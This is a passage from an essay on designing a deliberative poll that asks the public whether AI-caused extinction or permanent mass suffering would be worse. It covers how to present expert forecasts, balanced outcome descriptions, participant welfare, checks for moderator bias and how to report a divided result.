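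Shendruk argues that such numbers aren't backed by data and give a wild claim an air of authority. The briefing should include that objection, in the words of someone who believes it. It should also include low estimates, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% from 2022, with a note that that estimate predates ChatGPT. A list of quotes from the news would leave out most people with low estimates, since experts who expect nothing terrible rarely make headlines.

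Participants also need to know how fragile the forecasts are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey in which the median date for AI doing all human work moved by more than 69 years depending on how researchers defined the milestone. Some experts avoid numbers. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he expects a permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, after which most people could die. According to the same article, researchers' talk of probabilities sounds foreign to most people, so participants may find "ten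 out of a hundred worlds like ours" easier to picture than 10%.

The briefing shouldn't use policy opinions as forecasts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but people can want that for many reasons. Experts also don't agree that extinction is the main worry. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to pick their top three concerns for the next five years, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. The centralisation of power, the concern most relevant to dystopian survival, came second with 23.5%.

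None of these forecasts helps determine which outcome would be worse. Organisers could hold one session on how bad each outcome would be and another on how likely it is, using the split design that Farrar and colleagues used in New Haven. Half of the groups would start with severity and half with likelihood, and everyone would answer a short questionnaire between sessions. If the likelihood session changes people's views about severity, they are probably mixing the two judgments.

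### Describing extreme suffering

The fairest solution is to describe the two outcomes being compared in the same way and at the same length, without pictures or music. A billion people in pain is hard to imagine, so readers may feel nothing. A photograph of one tortured child would move them strongly, but it would also push them towards one answer.

Each description could begin with one person. For Outcome B, a woman wakes in pain in a camp, works until she collapses, and knows that her children will live the same way. For Outcome A, a man watches his family fall ill and dies a few days later, knowing that nobody will be left after them. The descriptions could then put the numbers in a form people can picture, such as one person in eight for one billion out of eight billion, and about 400 generations for 10,000 years. Both could end by covering the immediate harm and the long-term future,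 because Schubert and colleagues found that people's answers shift depending on which of the two they have in mind.

Organisers can test the descriptions of the outcomes before using them by asking a few hundred people from outside the poll to read them and say which outcome the writers seem to think is worse. If 80% name the same one, the descriptions are probably slanted.

The briefing also has to include moral views on which people actually disagree about the answer.

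| View | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Total welfare counts | Extinction prevents an enormous number of lives, most of them worth living |
| Only people who exist at some point can lose out | Extinction is terrible for the eight billion who die, but those who are never born lose nothing |
| Suffering comes first | Ordinary lives, however many, can't make up for lives of agony |
| Freedom, justice and achievement matter too | Extinction ends every human project, and Outcome B makes a great injustice almost permanent |
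| Some things are not ours to weigh | Life may be sacred, or it may be wrong to trade one group's agony for other people's lives |

For each view, someone who holds it should write the case, and an opponent should check that the case is clear and factually accurate. Five views won't cover everything, so if many people in the pilot give a reason that isn't on the list, the organisers should add it.

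### Whether people will engage

Some evidence suggests that participants will lose interest when they hear about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last of the six themes. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

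The test measured which short message was most likely to get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. A theme that performs worse on that measure can still hold the attention of someone who has agreed to spend a weekend on it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, although they worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

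If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about reminders of death, some people will skim the briefing's pages on extinction or dismiss them as science fiction. Organisers can check for this by seeing whether participants score worse on factual questions about extinction than on questions about the rest of the briefing. They shouldn't fix it by opening with jobs and children, since that could change the priorities they are trying to measure.

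An invitation that mentions extinction in the first line will attract people who already worry about it, but people can't give informed consent if they are never told about the subject. The first letter could invite people to discuss the long-term future of AI, and the consent page could then describe both outcomes plainly before anyone commits. Counting the people who leave at that page shows how much the subject affects the sample.

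### Distress and the right to withdraw

Participants will spend hours discussing death and torture, and some will have survived a war or recently lost someone. Organizers need not avoid the subject, because members of the public have deliberated about death before. In France's citizens' convention on the end of life, 184 people chosen by lottery discussed assisted dying over nine sessions in 2022 and 2023. Researchers in Maryland have held community forums on who should get a ventilator if a disaster leaves too few for everyone.

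Those discussions concerned decisions that doctors and lawmakers would have to make. A weekend discussing extinction could leave people feeling that they can do nothing about it. It may help to tell participants who will receive the results, as Minozzi and colleagues did with their senators. Organisers could also hold a session on what people are doing to reduce these risks, as long as it comes after the final questionnaire.

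The Declaration of Helsinki, which sets out ethical principles for medical research, gives participants the right to withdraw at any time without reprisal. In this poll, that would mean:

- People can skip any question or leave a discussion without giving a reason.
- Anyone who leaves early still gets the full payment, since losing $200 would put pressure on people to stay.
- A trained counsellor is available throughout, so that the moderator doesn't have to look after one person and run a discussion at the same time.
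- Organisers contact everyone a week later, because some people may only become upset after the event.
- Refugees and survivors of violence get the same warning as everyone else and decide for themselves. Excluding them would remove people who know more about extreme suffering than the experts do.

Minozzi and colleagues asked their participants whether thinking about immigration made them anxious, worried or afraid, and found no clear difference between those who talked and those who worked alone. They note that engaging with an issue can relieve anxiety caused by uncertainty but increase anxiety about a real risk. A poll on worst cases should ask the same questions in all three arms. Some extra worry may be a reasonable response to the briefing, but trouble sleeping a week later is a harm, and organisers should decide before the event how many reports of it would make them stop.

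Withdrawals can bias the results if the people who leave are those most disturbed by suffering. Organisers can reduce this bias by letting people who leave the discussion still answer the final questionnaire. For those who don't answer, organisers can calculate the lowest and highest possible results. Suppose 25 of the 325 people in the discussion arm don't answer, and 105 of the remaining 300 (35%) find extinction uniquely bad. The share would be 32% if none of the missing 25 agreed and 40% if all of them did. Both are well above 23%, so the withdrawals don't change the main finding.

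### Signs of failure

Organisers should write down what failure would look like before they see any results.

| Sign | What may have gone wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A group's answers shift towards its moderator's | The moderator steered the group | Assign moderators at random and record their own answers beforehand |
| Knowledge doesn't rise | People ignored or misunderstood the briefing | Compare scores on factual questions in all three arms |
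| Answers reverse with the wording | People have no settled view, or misread the question | Compare the "worse" and "less bad" versions |
| Views fade within months | The weekend persuaded people only briefly | Ask again after six months, with reasons |
| Answers within each group become alike | People conformed | Compare the spread of answers before and after |

Sandefur and colleagues checked for moderator influence in Tanzania and found none, but they cite an earlier study of deliberation about oil money in São Tomé and Príncipe in which group leaders largely determined the results. Finding no influence in this poll would be less reassuring, because with 33 groups and one moderator for each, it would reliably detect only a strong relationship, a correlation of about 0.47 or more. Organisers should also listen to recordings of the groups whose opinions changed most.

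Knowledge should rise in both briefed arms, though not necessarily by the same amount. In Tanzania, the video alone raised knowledge scores by 0.13 standard deviations, and the video plus deliberation raised them by 0.33. If opinions in the discussion arm change a lot but knowledge does not rise, group pressure or a persuasive speaker is a more likely explanation than learning.

More agreement isn't always a bad sign, since people may agree more because they heard a good argument. O'Malley and colleagues found that opinions moved closer together on six of eight questions among people who deliberated, compared with three of eight in the other groups, though only two of the six changes were statistically significant. Luskin and colleagues treat homogenisation, polarisation and domination by advantaged members as three possible distortions, and organisers should look at all three together. If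 groups become more uniform but each settles on a different answer, the result depends on how participants were assigned to groups.

Views can fade because people hear new arguments or forget the old ones, so the six-month questionnaire should ask respondents to give the best case for each side and say whether anything has changed their minds. The survey-only arm has to stay unbriefed until then, so the organisers can't offer its members a discussion before they complete that questionnaire.

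### Reporting a divided result

The poll may well end without a winner. Suppose the third question produces these answers after the weekend:

| | Survey only | Briefing only | Briefing plus discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is worse | 52% | 45% | 41% |
| Mass suffering is worse | 24% | 33% | 38% |
| Equally bad | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Can't or won't compare | 14% | 11% | 9% |

A fair summary is that people who learned about and discussed the outcomes were more evenly divided than people who did neither. The headline "Informed public fears extinction most" would be misleading, because extinction leads by only 3 points in the discussion arm and the margin of error on that lead is about 12. "Public turns towards preventing suffering" would describe the direction of change correctly but omit that neither side has a majority. To resist the temptation to tell a more striking story, organisers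 can announce in advance that they will call the result divided unless one side leads by more than the margin of error under both wordings.

The report should also show how many people changed their minds in each direction. If 20% of participants switch from extinction to suffering and another 20% switch the other way, the totals stay the same although 40% of participants have changed their answer. O'Malley and colleagues measured this as absolute rather than net change, and the difference between their groups was much less clear on that measure.

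The poll's report should give each camp's main reasons next to its numbers, in words its members accept, and do the same for people who refused to compare the outcomes. Answers to the other questions may show agreement that the ranking hides. If people on both sides would spend at least a third of the money on each danger, a government can act on that without deciding who is right. But it could not claim that this divided public had endorsed using mass surveillance to prevent extinction if that raised the risk of permanent tyranny.
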